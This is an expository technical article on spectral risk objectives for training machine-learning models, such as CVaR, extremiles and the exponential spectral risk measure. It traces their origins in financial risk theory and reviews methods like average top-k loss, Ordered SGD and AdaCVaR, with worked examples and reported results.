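# Training machine-learning models on spectral risk objectives

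## Weighted sums of sorted losses, from the average to the maximum

A spectral risk objective for training a machine-learning model sorts the model's losses on the training examples from smallest to largest and adds them up with weights that never decrease along that order. Equal weights give the average loss, putting all the weight on the last place gives the largest loss, and every other spectral risk has a value between these two. Statisticians also call the sum an L-risk. The word "spectral" comes from finance, where Acerbi (2001) used it in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* for a measure of portfolio risk. Machine-learning researchers have studied such objectives since about 2017, mostly for uses where a few large errors matter more than many small ones.

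Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on one example. For a model that predicts the strength of concrete, the loss may be the squared difference between the predicted and measured strengths. For a model that sorts photographs into classes, it is often the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The model's parameters are written w, and ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i of a training set with n examples. An algorithm cannot minimise n numbers at once, so the designer must combine them into one. In *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022) have the designer first choose an individual loss for single examples and then, as a separate decision, an aggregate loss for the whole training set.

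The usual aggregate is the average, (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w), and training by minimising it is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The average over a representative sample estimates the expected loss on new examples, and a sum of separate terms lets an algorithm process the data a few examples at a time. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022) acknowledge both advantages in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* but call the average "an often unquestioned modeling choice".

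Their alternative begins by sorting. Let ℓ₍₁₎(w) ≤ … ≤ ℓ₍ₙ₎(w) be the same n losses in ascending order. The spectral risk is

R(w) = σ₁ℓ₍₁₎(w) + σ₂ℓ₍₂₎(w) + … + σₙℓ₍ₙ₎(w),

where the weights satisfy 0 ≤ σ₁ ≤ … ≤ σₙ and add up to one. The list of weights is the spectrum. The weights belong to places in the ranking and not to particular examples, so an example's weight can change during training whenever the model improves on it faster or more slowly than on the others.

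A list of n weights fits only a training set of size n, so most authors derive the weights from a density s(t) on the interval from 0 to 1, where t is relative rank. Mehta and colleagues take σᵢ to be the area under s between (i−1)/n and i/n, so the weights add up to 1 for every n. *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) uses s(i/n)/n instead. For the density s(t) = 2t and five examples, these weights add up to 1.2. The difference vanishes as n grows, but it can confuse readers who compare small examples across papers. We use the area rule below.

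### Five spectra and two models

Suppose that two models have the following losses on the same five examples, each list already in ascending order:

- Model A: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 2.5
- Model B: 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1

Model A does very well on three examples and badly on one, while Model B is mediocre on all four. The table gives each model's risk under the five standard spectra.

| Objective | Density s(t) | Weights for five examples | Model A | Model B |
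|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (ERM) | 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 1/α for t > 1−α, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.650 | 1.050 |
| Extremile, r = 2 | r·t^(r−1) | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 1.232 | 0.980 |
| ESRM, ρ = 1 | ρe^(ρt)/(e^ρ − 1) | 0.129, 0.157, 0.192, 0.235, 0.287 | 1.026 | 0.939 |
| Maximum | all mass at t = 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.500 | 1.100 |

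By the mean, A is the better model. By each of the other four measures, B is.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share α of the losses. With α = 0.4 and five examples, it averages the worst two losses, so model A's CVaR is (0.8 + 2.5)/2 = 1.65. CVaR is also called the superquantile, expected shortfall or average top-k loss, and many papers label it by the share they leave out, 1−α, rather than the share they keep. A second formula, which uses a threshold on the loss, makes CVaR convenient to optimise.

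With r = 2, the extremile is the expected value of the larger of two losses drawn at random, with replacement, from the five examples. The largest loss is selected with probability 9/25 = 0.36, the next with probability 7/25 = 0.28, and so on down to 1/25 for the smallest, which matches the weights in the table. For any whole number r, the extremile is the expected largest loss in r draws. The exponential spectral risk measure (ESRM) has no such interpretation, but its weights grow by a constant factor from the smallest loss to the largest, here e^0.2, or about 22 per cent at each step. Mehta and colleagues trace this measure to work on futures clearinghouses, which have to decide how much money traders must deposit against possible losses.

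Each of the three families has a parameter that moves the risk from the average loss to the maximum. CVaR is the mean at α = 1 and the maximum once α is no larger than 1/n. The extremile is the mean at r = 1, the ESRM approaches the mean as ρ goes to zero, and both approach the maximum as their parameter grows. In the example, the ranking of the two models changes close to the average in each family, so a practitioner who moves only slightly away from the average may choose a different model. Model B has the lower CVaR once α falls below 5/6. The two models tie at r ≈ 1.25 under the extremile and at ρ ≈ 0.55 under the ESRM.

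The families also differ in whether they give every loss some weight. If the three smallest losses of model A increase from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.8 each, the mean rises from 0.80 to 1.14 and the extremile from 1.232 to 1.412, but CVaR of the worst two stays at 1.65 because its first three weights are zero. That is acceptable for some purposes, but Acerbi recommends a spectrum that is positive everywhere for an investor who wants to distinguish portfolios that differ only in their milder outcomes.

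### Why the weights must not decrease

The condition σ₁ ≤ … ≤ σₙ reflects caution about large losses. It also keeps the objective convex whenever the individual losses are convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. If no small step from a point lowers the value of a convex function, that point is a global minimum.

For example, the extremile with r = 2 has weights 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 when n = 3. Suppose the losses on examples 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. If we ignore the sorting for now, we can assign the three weights to these losses in six possible orders.

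| Weights on examples 1, 2, 3 (in ninths) | Weighted sum of the losses |
|---|---|
| 5, 1, 3 | 0.733 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.667 |
| 3, 1, 5 | 0.667 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 0.533 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.533 |
| 1, 5, 3 | 0.467 |

The first row gives the heaviest weight to the largest loss and the lightest to the smallest. Its sum is the spectral risk, which is the largest of the six. The sorted order gives the largest sum for any losses and weights. If one example has a larger loss than another but a smaller weight, swapping their weights raises the sum by the difference of the weights times the difference of the losses. Repeating such swaps leads to the sorted order, where no swap can raise the sum further.

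One can also average the six orders, e.g. by mixing the first two rows half and half. The set of all such averages is the permutahedron of the spectrum. For three examples it is a flat hexagon with the six rows of the table as its corners. A mixture of corners gives the same mixture of their sums, so no point inside the hexagon can exceed the best corner. For any number of examples, therefore,

R(w) = the maximum of Σ qᵢℓᵢ(w) over all q in the permutahedron.

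Convexity follows in two steps. For a fixed q, the sum Σ qᵢℓᵢ(w) is convex in w because the losses are convex and the weights are non-negative. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, because a line segment that lies above every function also lies above their maximum.

If the weights decreased, the first row of the table would have weights 1/9, 5/9 and 3/9, and the sorted sum would be the smallest of the six. It would then be a minimum of convex functions, which need not be convex. For example, a model with a single parameter w between −1 and 1 might have the three losses 1 + w, 1 − w and 1. In ascending order they are 1 − |w|, 1 and 1 + |w|. The weights 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 give R(w) = 1 + (4/9)|w|, which has its minimum at zero. The reversed weights give 1 − (4/9)|w|, which has its maximum at zero and its minima at −1 and 1. Decreasing weights are useful when the largest losses come from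 faulty data, but the objective is then no longer guaranteed to be convex.

The set of weightings in the maximum form also shows how cautious a spectrum is. With three examples and equal weights, the hexagon shrinks to the single point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With all the weight on the largest loss, it becomes the whole triangle of possible weightings, and CVaR of the worst two gives a smaller triangle inside that one. Enlarging the set can raise the risk but never lower it. Spectral risk can also be interpreted as protection against a shift in the data, since each q in the maximum is a way of reweighting the training set.

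The argument for convexity requires each ℓᵢ to be convex in the parameters, which holds for linear regression with the squared loss and for logistic regression, but not for deep neural networks. For a network, the maximum form still holds, but the spectral risk may have false valleys. Even smooth losses produce a spectral risk with kinks, like the tip of the V above, at parameter values where two losses tie and the ranking changes. Between the kinks, the gradient is the weighted sum of the gradients of the sorted losses. Mehta and colleagues compute all n losses, sort them, form the weighted sum and obtain its gradient by automatic differentiation. At a tie, any order of the tied examples yields a subgradient, a direction used in place of the gradient at a kink. The drawback is that every step needs the losses on the whole training set, because an example's rank depends on all the others.

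### Origins in finance

The condition on the weights first appeared in finance, where banks commonly summarised a portfolio's risk by its value at risk, the level that the loss exceeds with no more than a given small probability. This measure can penalise diversification. For example, two bonds from unrelated issuers might each have a 4 per cent chance of default and lose 70 per cent of their value in a default. At the 5 per cent level, each bond has a value at risk of zero, because its chance of default is below 5 per cent. For a portfolio split equally between them, the chance of at least one default is 7.84 per cent and the value at risk is 35 per cent, although most people would call the portfolio safer than either bond alone.

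In 1999 Artzner and colleagues proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. In terms of losses, the first is that a portfolio whose loss is never smaller than another's has at least as much risk. The second, subadditivity, is that the risk of two portfolios together does not exceed the sum of their risks. The third is that doubling a portfolio doubles its risk, and the fourth is that adding a guaranteed loss raises the risk by the amount of that loss. Value at risk violates subadditivity, as the two bonds show, but CVaR satisfies it. CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is 56 per cent for a single bond and about 36 per cent for the mixed portfolio.

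Acerbi asked whether CVaR was the only tail average with these properties. He calls it expected shortfall and uses the name CVaR for a closely related quantity that may not be coherent when the distribution has jumps. Any average of coherent measures is also coherent, so he mixed CVaRs at all tail fractions and rearranged the integral to get a weighted average of all outcomes in which worse outcomes never weigh less. He then proved that, conversely, a weighted average of the sorted outcomes is coherent only if its weights are non-negative, add up to one and never favour a better outcome over a worse one. Acerbi works with profits sorted from worst to best, so his weights decrease. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) follows the same convention for the returns of a learning agent.

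A small example shows why the converse holds. Suppose that, of three equally likely scenarios, portfolio X loses 1 only in the first and portfolio Y loses 1 only in the second. With weights 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 on the losses sorted from smallest to largest, each portfolio has a risk of 5/9, and the combined portfolio has a risk of 8/9, less than the sum of 10/9. With the weights reversed, each has a risk of 1/9, but the combined portfolio has a risk of 4/9, more than the sum of 2/9. Subadditivity and convexity are equivalent for a measure in which doubling the losses doubles the risk, so the same restriction on the weights ensures that diversification is not penalized and that the training objective is convex.

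Acerbi's construction works for a finite sample as well, and the example from above makes it concrete. The extremile weights 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36 form a staircase that starts at 0.04 and rises by 0.08 at each of four steps. The bottom layer covers all five losses and contributes 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 times their mean. The next layer covers the worst four and contributes 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 times their average. The remaining layers contribute 0.24 times the average of the worst three, 0.16 times that of the worst two and 0.08 times the largest loss. For model A this comes to

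0.20 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 0.975 + 0.24 × 1.233 + 0.16 × 1.65 + 0.08 × 2.5 = 1.232,

the value in the first table. The shares 0.20, 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08 add up to one, so the extremile is a mixture of five CVaRs. If the staircase went down anywhere, one of the shares would be negative and the sum would no longer be a mixture.

Pichler (2018), in *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization*, gives the same decomposition for losses with any distribution. He also recalls Kusuoka's theorem that, under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the losses is the largest value over some family of CVaR mixtures. Spectral risks are the case where that family has one member.

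This theory does not determine which spectrum to use. Acerbi sees no financial argument for preferring any admissible choice and leaves it to the investor's own attitude to risk. The subtitle of the journal version, *Spectral measures of risk* (2002), reflects this view in the phrase "representation of subjective risk aversion". Acerbi notes that an insurance theorem by Wang from the mid-1990s closely resembles his own. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) connects spectral measures with the dual theory of choice that the economist Menahem Yaari published in 1987. In standard expected utility theory, a cautious person counts a loss of 2 as more than twice as bad as a loss of 1. In Yaari's theory, a cautious person counts losses at their actual size but gives more weight to bad outcomes. Choosing a spectrum for training is therefore partly a substitute for choosing an individual loss. An engineer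 who knew the true harm from every error could put it into ℓᵢ and then average, provided that total harm was what mattered.

### Where the average is the wrong target

That proviso often fails. In an average, small improvements on many examples can offset one large error, as they do for model A. This is reasonable when a single party bears all the costs and only their sum matters, as when a retailer forecasts the sales of thousands of products. It is harder to defend in medicine, where a patient whose disease is missed gains nothing from other patients' accurate diagnoses. Surplus electricity in a mild week cannot make up for a shortage in a cold one. A robot's smooth runs do not undo a collision, and a financial firm that fails in one bad quarter does not collect the profits of later good ones. *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization* (2026)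 likewise looks beyond ERM because rare and extreme losses determine whether a system is reliable in high-stakes settings.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays, with three board-certified radiologists on 666 test images from Stanford. CheXzero learned from images and their clinical reports, without separate disease labels. The paper measured overall accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease above one without it. CheXzero's AUC was 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest), 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity, which is as good as the radiologists or better.

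Yang and colleagues measured underdiagnosis, i.e. how often a sick patient is passed as healthy, and found larger gaps between demographic groups for the model than for the radiologists. In a collection of more than 350,000 images from Boston, the model's rates were higher for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients, and higher still for Black women. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points. On Spanish images, the gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the youngest adults and the oldest patients exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48. Some of these figures come from few images. The largest gap, 100 points between age groups for breathing tubes in the windpipe, comes from 163 images.

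CheXzero is clear evidence that a good overall score can hide poor results for some patients, but weaker evidence for spectral training. A spectral objective ignores group membership, so it helps young women only to the extent that their images are among those with large training losses. Yang and colleagues also found that groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. Part of the gap in missed disease may therefore come from applying one decision threshold to groups whose scores differ, and a new threshold might narrow it without retraining.

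Weather forecasting also shows that bad results on extreme cases can be hard to interpret. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that AI models such as GraphCast had smaller overall errors than the leading European physics-based model for 2020, but larger errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They concluded that the AI models extrapolate poorly beyond the weather in their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute this inference. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible futures, and even a perfect forecast of that average is too mild on days selected because they turned out extreme. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection and repeated their test on days selected by the forecast,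 and the ranking was the same.

The reply is still plausible, because newer AI systems that predict a range of outcomes do well on records. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four of them on 2022, and for heat and cold records they beat the physics-based ensemble, a set of parallel forecasts, at almost every lead time. For wind, the advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that 39 to 45 per cent of observed heat records lay above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, against 9 to 17 per cent for the AI system WeatherNext 2. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the developers of these systems changed the individual loss, because they changed what the model has to predict for each example. Poor performance on extreme cases is therefore a reason to examine both the individual loss and how the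 losses are combined before blaming the average.

The fields that researchers cite as motivation for spectral training only partly overlap with those where they have tested it. Mehta and colleagues cite energy planning, materials engineering and financial regulation. They train linear models on a synthetic data set and on data for predicting the cooling load of buildings, the compressive strength of concrete and the water resistance of sailing yachts. They also retrain only the last layer of a network to classify wildlife photographs. The concrete task matches materials engineering fairly well, but a building's cooling load has little to do with planning an energy system, and none of the experiments concerns finance, medicine or robotics.

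In finance, the main use of spectral risk is measurement. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes it as widely used in financial risk management and actuarial science. That is evidence that it is a useful summary of losses, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on it predicts better. For robots, *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) builds spectral risk into conformal risk control, which uses held-out data to calibrate a system's decisions without retraining the underlying model.

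## Average top-k loss and CVaR: training on the worst fraction of examples

CVaR, the average of the worst share α of the losses, is one of the oldest spectral objectives in machine learning and still the most widely used. In 2000 Schölkopf and colleagues introduced the ν-SVM, and later work noticed that this classifier minimises the average of its largest losses. In the same year Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that makes CVaR much easier to minimise. Most later methods either use this formula or try to fix the problems that arise when researchers apply it to neural networks and small batches of data.

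### A threshold in place of the sort

Rockafellar and Uryasev replaced the sorting of the losses with a search for a single number, the threshold λ:

CVaR = the minimum over λ of λ + (1/(αn)) Σ (ℓᵢ − λ)₊

Here (x)₊ equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so an example with a loss below λ adds nothing to the sum.

The formula follows from the maximum form of the spectral risk. For CVaR, the permutahedron contains every weighting that adds up to one and gives no example more than 1/(αn). For any such weighting q and any number λ,

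Σ qᵢℓᵢ = λ + Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ) ≤ λ + (1/(αn)) Σ (ℓᵢ − λ)₊.

The equality holds because the weights add up to one. The inequality holds because the right-hand side drops the negative differences and raises the weights on the positive ones to the cap. The right-hand side is therefore at least CVaR for every λ. It equals CVaR when λ lies at the edge of the tail, because the least favourable weighting then puts the full 1/(αn) on each loss above λ and nothing on any loss below it.

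Model A from the previous section has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.5. With α = 0.4, αn is 2, and the formula gives these values:

| λ | Losses above λ | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all five | 0 + 4.0/2 = 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.8, 2.5 | 0.2 + 3.1/2 = 1.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.8, 2.5 | 0.4 + 2.5/2 = 1.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.8, 2.5 | 0.6 + 2.1/2 = 1.65 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 + 1.7/2 = 1.65 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 + 1.0/2 = 2.00 |

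Any λ from 0.4 to 0.8 gives 1.65, the average of the two largest losses. Raising λ slightly within that range adds the increase to the first term and subtracts half of it for each of the two losses above λ, so the total stays the same. When αn is not a whole number, only one λ gives the minimum. With α = 0.5, it is λ = 0.4, where the expression equals 1.40 and the third-largest loss counts at half weight.

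The expression is a sum with one term per example, which suits stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD repeatedly draws a few examples at random and moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of their average loss. If every ℓᵢ is convex in the parameters w, the expression is jointly convex in w and λ, so an algorithm can adjust both at once.

Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, minimise the average of the k largest of n losses by updating the model parameters w and a threshold λ one example at a time. If the loss on the drawn example exceeds λ, their algorithm takes a gradient step on w and raises λ by 1 − k/n times the step size. Otherwise it lowers λ by k/n times the step size and changes w only through a penalty that keeps the parameters small. The upward and downward moves cancel on average when a fraction k/n of the examples have losses above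 λ, so λ drifts towards the cutoff for the k largest losses without any sorting.

### How test error depends on k

Fan and colleagues argued that the maximum loss (k = 1) and the average loss (k = n) each have a characteristic fault. They illustrated both with 200 points in a plane that a straight line has to divide into two classes. With the average loss, the line cut through a small cluster of unusual points, because the logistic loss is positive even for points on the correct side of the line, and many small losses from the large clusters outweighed a few big ones from the small cluster. With the maximum loss, a single outlier determined where the line went. With k = 10, the line came close to the best possible one. Subtracting λ sets the losses of the easy points to zero, so they no longer affect the line, and averaging over ten examples sufficiently reduces the influence of one outlier.

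They then trained linear classifiers on eight public data sets, using half of each for training, a quarter for choosing k and the penalty strength, and a quarter for testing. The table gives the percentage of test examples misclassified by the classifiers trained with the logistic loss, averaged over ten random splits.

| Data set | Examples | Maximum | Average | Top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 432 | 22.4 | 20.5 | 16.8 |
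| Australian | 690 | 19.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| German | 1,000 | 28.2 | 25.4 | 23.3 |
| Titanic | 2,201 | 26.5 | 22.8 | 22.4 |
| Madelon | 2,600 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 39.7 |
| Splice | 3,175 | 23.6 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 21.3 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Phoneme | 5,404 | 28.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |

The maximum loss performed worst on every data set. The top-k loss beat the average loss by 3.7 points on Monk and 2.6 on Australian, the two smallest data sets, where results also varied by two to three points between splits. On the others, the gain was about two points or less. With the hinge loss, which is zero for examples well on the correct side of the decision boundary, the gain was smaller on most data sets, as one would expect if the benefit comes from ignoring easy examples. In linear regression on four further data sets, the top-k version of the squared loss reduced the error by less than 1.5 per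 cent.

Fan and colleagues fixed the penalty and varied k on four of the data sets. The error was high at k = 1, fell as more examples diluted the outliers, and rose again as k approached n on some data sets, including Monk and Phoneme. All four had a range of k that gave lower error than both k = 1 and k = n.

This is good evidence that minimizing the average loss does not always give the lowest error rate. It is little evidence of protection against large losses, because the test measured the share of all examples that the model got wrong. The comparison also slightly favours the top-k loss. One choice of k gives the average loss, so the top-k method can do worse than the average only through an unlucky choice of k.

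Fan and colleagues also proved that top-k training can fail to find the best classifier if k is too small. When identical inputs sometimes have different labels, every classifier makes some mistakes, and the lowest achievable error rate is called the Bayes error. For the usual decreasing losses, and ignoring inputs where both labels are equally likely, top-k training on unlimited data can recover the best classifier only if k/n is at least the Bayes error. Recovery is guaranteed once k/n exceeds the lowest achievable expected loss, which for the hinge loss is twice the Bayes error.

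An example shows what happens below the limit. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of examples apart, and 80 per cent are in class 1 and 20 per cent in class 2. The model must give them all the same probability p of class 1. Under the average logistic loss, the best p is 0.8. Under CVaR with α = 0.5 it is 0.6, and for any α up to 0.4 it is 0.5, which no longer favours either class. The worst losses come from the minority, and the model can reduce them only by becoming less confident about every example. At p = 0.5, every example has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

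### Ordered SGD: the worst examples in each batch

*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) describes a practical defect of the threshold formula when training uses small batches, as it does for neural networks. In a batch drawn uniformly at random, only about a fraction α of the examples have a loss above λ. The formula multiplies their gradients by 1/α, and the other examples contribute no gradient. With α = 0.1 and a batch of 64, about six examples determine the step, each with its gradient multiplied by 10. With α = 0.01, more than half of such batches contain no example with a loss above λ, and most of the others contain only one or two, each with its gradient multiplied by 100.

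Kawaguchi and Lu (2020) dropped the threshold in *Ordered SGD*. Their algorithm draws a random batch of s examples, computes the losses, keeps the q largest and takes a gradient step on their average. Implementing this requires changing one line of ordinary training code.

Kawaguchi and Lu showed that the algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the ranked losses. The weight of each place in the ranking is the probability that the loss in that place is among the q largest in a random batch of s examples, divided by q. This objective differs from CVaR at α = q/s because a random batch can contain too many or too few of the hardest examples. For example, take the five losses of model A, with s = 3 and q = 1. Of the ten possible batches, six have the largest loss as their maximum, three have the second-largest and one has the third-largest. From the smallest loss to the largest, the weights are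 therefore 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the risk of model A is 1.78, compared with 1.82 for CVaR at α = 1/3.

These weights never decrease, so the objective is a spectral risk that depends on the batch size. With q = 1, it is the expected maximum of s losses drawn without replacement. For a large training set, this is almost exactly the extremile with r = s. As s and q grow in proportion, the weights approach the step function of CVaR. Kawaguchi and Lu proved that the algorithm converges to the minimum of this objective for convex losses and approaches a stationary point for a class of mildly non-convex ones. That class excludes networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and all the networks in their main experiments used ReLU units.

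In those experiments the batch size was 64, and q shrank during training, which moved the objective from the average loss towards the maximum. q started at 64, so the first steps were ordinary SGD, then fell to 32 when training accuracy reached 80 per cent, 16 at 90 per cent, 8 at 95 per cent and 4 at 99.5 per cent.

Averaged over ten runs, ordered SGD had a lower test error than ordinary SGD on each of the 18 combinations of data set, model and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). With augmentation, the error fell from 8.08 to 7.04 per cent on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from 29.95 to 28.31 per cent on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). With the larger networks, ordered SGD also took slightly less time per epoch (one pass through the data) than ordinary SGD, because it computes gradients for only q examples.

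Part of the ordered version's advantage came from using one learning rate throughout the main experiments. When Kawaguchi and Lu gave both methods the rate that worked best for ordinary SGD on CIFAR-10, the gap narrowed, with errors of 6.94 per cent for ordinary SGD and 6.46 per cent for the ordered version. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the ordered version reduced the error by less than 5 per cent of its value in 13 of the 18 cases and raised it slightly in one, from 7.92 to 8.03 per cent on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. Like Fan and colleagues, Kawaguchi and Lu measured average accuracy, so their results do not show whether the largest test losses became smaller.

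### AdaCVaR: learning which examples to draw

Curi and colleagues did measure the tail. They traced the trouble with the threshold formula to the way it draws examples: it samples uniformly and then discards most of the sample. Their algorithm, AdaCVaR, learns to draw hard examples more often, in a loop of four steps:

1. Give every example a score, initially 1, and convert the scores into sampling probabilities, none of them larger than 1/(αn).
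2. Draw an example, or a small batch, with these probabilities.
3. Take an ordinary SGD step on its loss.
4. Multiply the score of that example by an exponential factor that grows with its loss divided by its sampling probability, and return to step 1.

The division in step 4 corrects for the fact that the algorithm rarely draws low-probability examples. The cap in step 1 comes from a determinantal point process, which here chooses random subsets of exactly αn examples and favours those with high scores. A subset cannot contain the same example twice, so when one example is drawn at random from the subset, each example's probability of being drawn is at most 1/(αn). The maximum form of CVaR has the same cap, so the sampler in effect searches the permutahedron for the least favourable weighting while SGD lowers the loss under the current one. Hard examples have more influence because they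 are drawn more often, so their gradients need no factor of 1/α.

Training starts close to ERM and moves gradually towards the tail. With α = 1 the algorithm remains ordinary SGD. Curi and colleagues proved that after T steps the expected gap to the lowest CVaR is of order √(n log n / T), plus the learner's error. For non-convex models the proof assumes a learner that can nearly solve any weighted training problem. No efficient algorithm can do this in general, so they relied on SGD's success in practice.

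The experiments compared AdaCVaR with ERM and with SGD on the threshold formula. The table shows three of the test results. The two linear models, for the CPU and Phoneme data, used α = 0.01.

| Data and measure | ERM | Threshold formula | AdaCVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU regression, CVaR | 9.95 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| CPU regression, average loss | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Phoneme, CVaR | 2.63 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
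| Phoneme, average loss | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Phoneme, accuracy | 76% | 47% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, CVaR | 2.49 | 2.02 | 2.36 |
| CIFAR-10, average loss | 0.24 | 1.32 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94% | 59% | 94% |

In the CPU regression, both tail methods cut CVaR by more than three quarters and nearly doubled the average loss. This trade-off is expected when training on CVaR. The simple formula did as well as the new algorithm on this task.

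The classification results are harder to interpret. The threshold formula reached a lower CVaR than AdaCVaR on seven of the eight linear classification tasks, but its accuracy was poor. Curi and colleagues explain that it learned nearly uniform predictions. Its losses of 0.69 on Phoneme fit this explanation, since a model gets that loss by assigning both classes a probability of one half. They count this as a failure of the method, but the 80/20 example suggests that much of it is due to the objective. When α is 0.01 and the Bayes error is larger than α, hedging is the correct solution to that objective. AdaCVaR may have kept its accuracy partly because it stopped short of the minimum, and because its developers chose the settings for each classifier by validation accuracy.

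Optimisation was clearly also a problem for the deep network. SGD on the threshold formula never exceeded 70 per cent training accuracy, whereas AdaCVaR reached 85 per cent in seven epochs and ERM did so in nine. But AdaCVaR lowered the tail loss on CIFAR-10 by only 5 per cent compared with ERM, which is about one standard deviation across runs.

AdaCVaR did better when the training and test data differed. Curi and colleagues removed most of the majority class from the training sets, so that it became a 10 per cent minority, and left the test sets unchanged. On Splice, a data set of gene sequences, AdaCVaR classified 84 per cent of the test examples correctly and ERM 50 per cent. Repeating the rare examples until the classes were balanced raised ERM to 61 per cent and AdaCVaR to 89 per cent. Across all eight data sets, Curi and colleagues judged ERM with rebalancing comparable to AdaCVaR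 without it. A practitioner who knows which class is under-represented can therefore get much of the benefit by rebalancing, without a tail objective, so CVaR is more useful when nobody knows which examples will be too rare.

### CVaR training in 2026

AdaCVaR was still being used as a baseline seven years later. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, October 2026) tested it and SQwash, a CVaR training method from 2022, on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue. They used a ResNet18, a small network, and measured CVaR at tail fractions of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 on clean test images and at five levels of corruption.

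Their own method changes a trained network's predictions without changing the network itself. For each image, it builds a credal set of the class probabilities that are plausible given similar training images. The set is large for images unlike the training data. A decision rule then picks the prediction with the smallest expected loss above a threshold, under the worst-case class probabilities in the set. At all three tail fractions and every level of corruption, the method's CVaR was no higher than that of either CVaR-trained network. Its average loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

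The likely reason is that CVaR training can only reweight losses that occur in the training data. In Löhr and colleagues' driving simulation, an agent that minimised CVaR under estimated crash probabilities kept taking a dangerous shortcut as long as its data contained no crash. Their results show that changing a finished model's predictions can protect against tail losses at least as well as CVaR training.

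In network security, the main obstacle is the computation needed to find the tail. Encrypted-traffic classifiers have to recognise applications or attacks without reading the contents of data packets, and the best ones are now large pretrained models. A model can do well on average and still miss rare malicious traffic. But to find the worst 10 per cent of a pool of examples, CVaR training has to run the large model on the whole pool. *PERO* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a much smaller network to predict the losses. At each step, the small network scores a pool of candidates, the large model trains on those with the highest predicted losses, and the small network then learns from the large model's actual losses on them.

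If the predictions were exact, this would be Ordered SGD with the pool as the batch. They cannot be, because the small network receives the input but not the label. It can learn that a kind of traffic is difficult, but it cannot identify a familiar-looking example with an unexpected label, which may have the largest loss. Du and colleagues nevertheless found that PERO matched or exceeded other robust training methods in the tail and on average, with much less computation and memory. Their main contribution is the reduction in computation, since PERO keeps the CVaR objective and changes only how training finds the high-loss examples.

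In decision-focused learning, a model predicts unknown quantities such as travel times, and a solver chooses the best route for those predictions. The model is trained on regret, which in this example is how much longer the chosen route takes than the route that was actually fastest. In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) minimise the CVaR of regret. Because regret does not change when a prediction changes slightly, they train on a smoother loss that is never less than regret.

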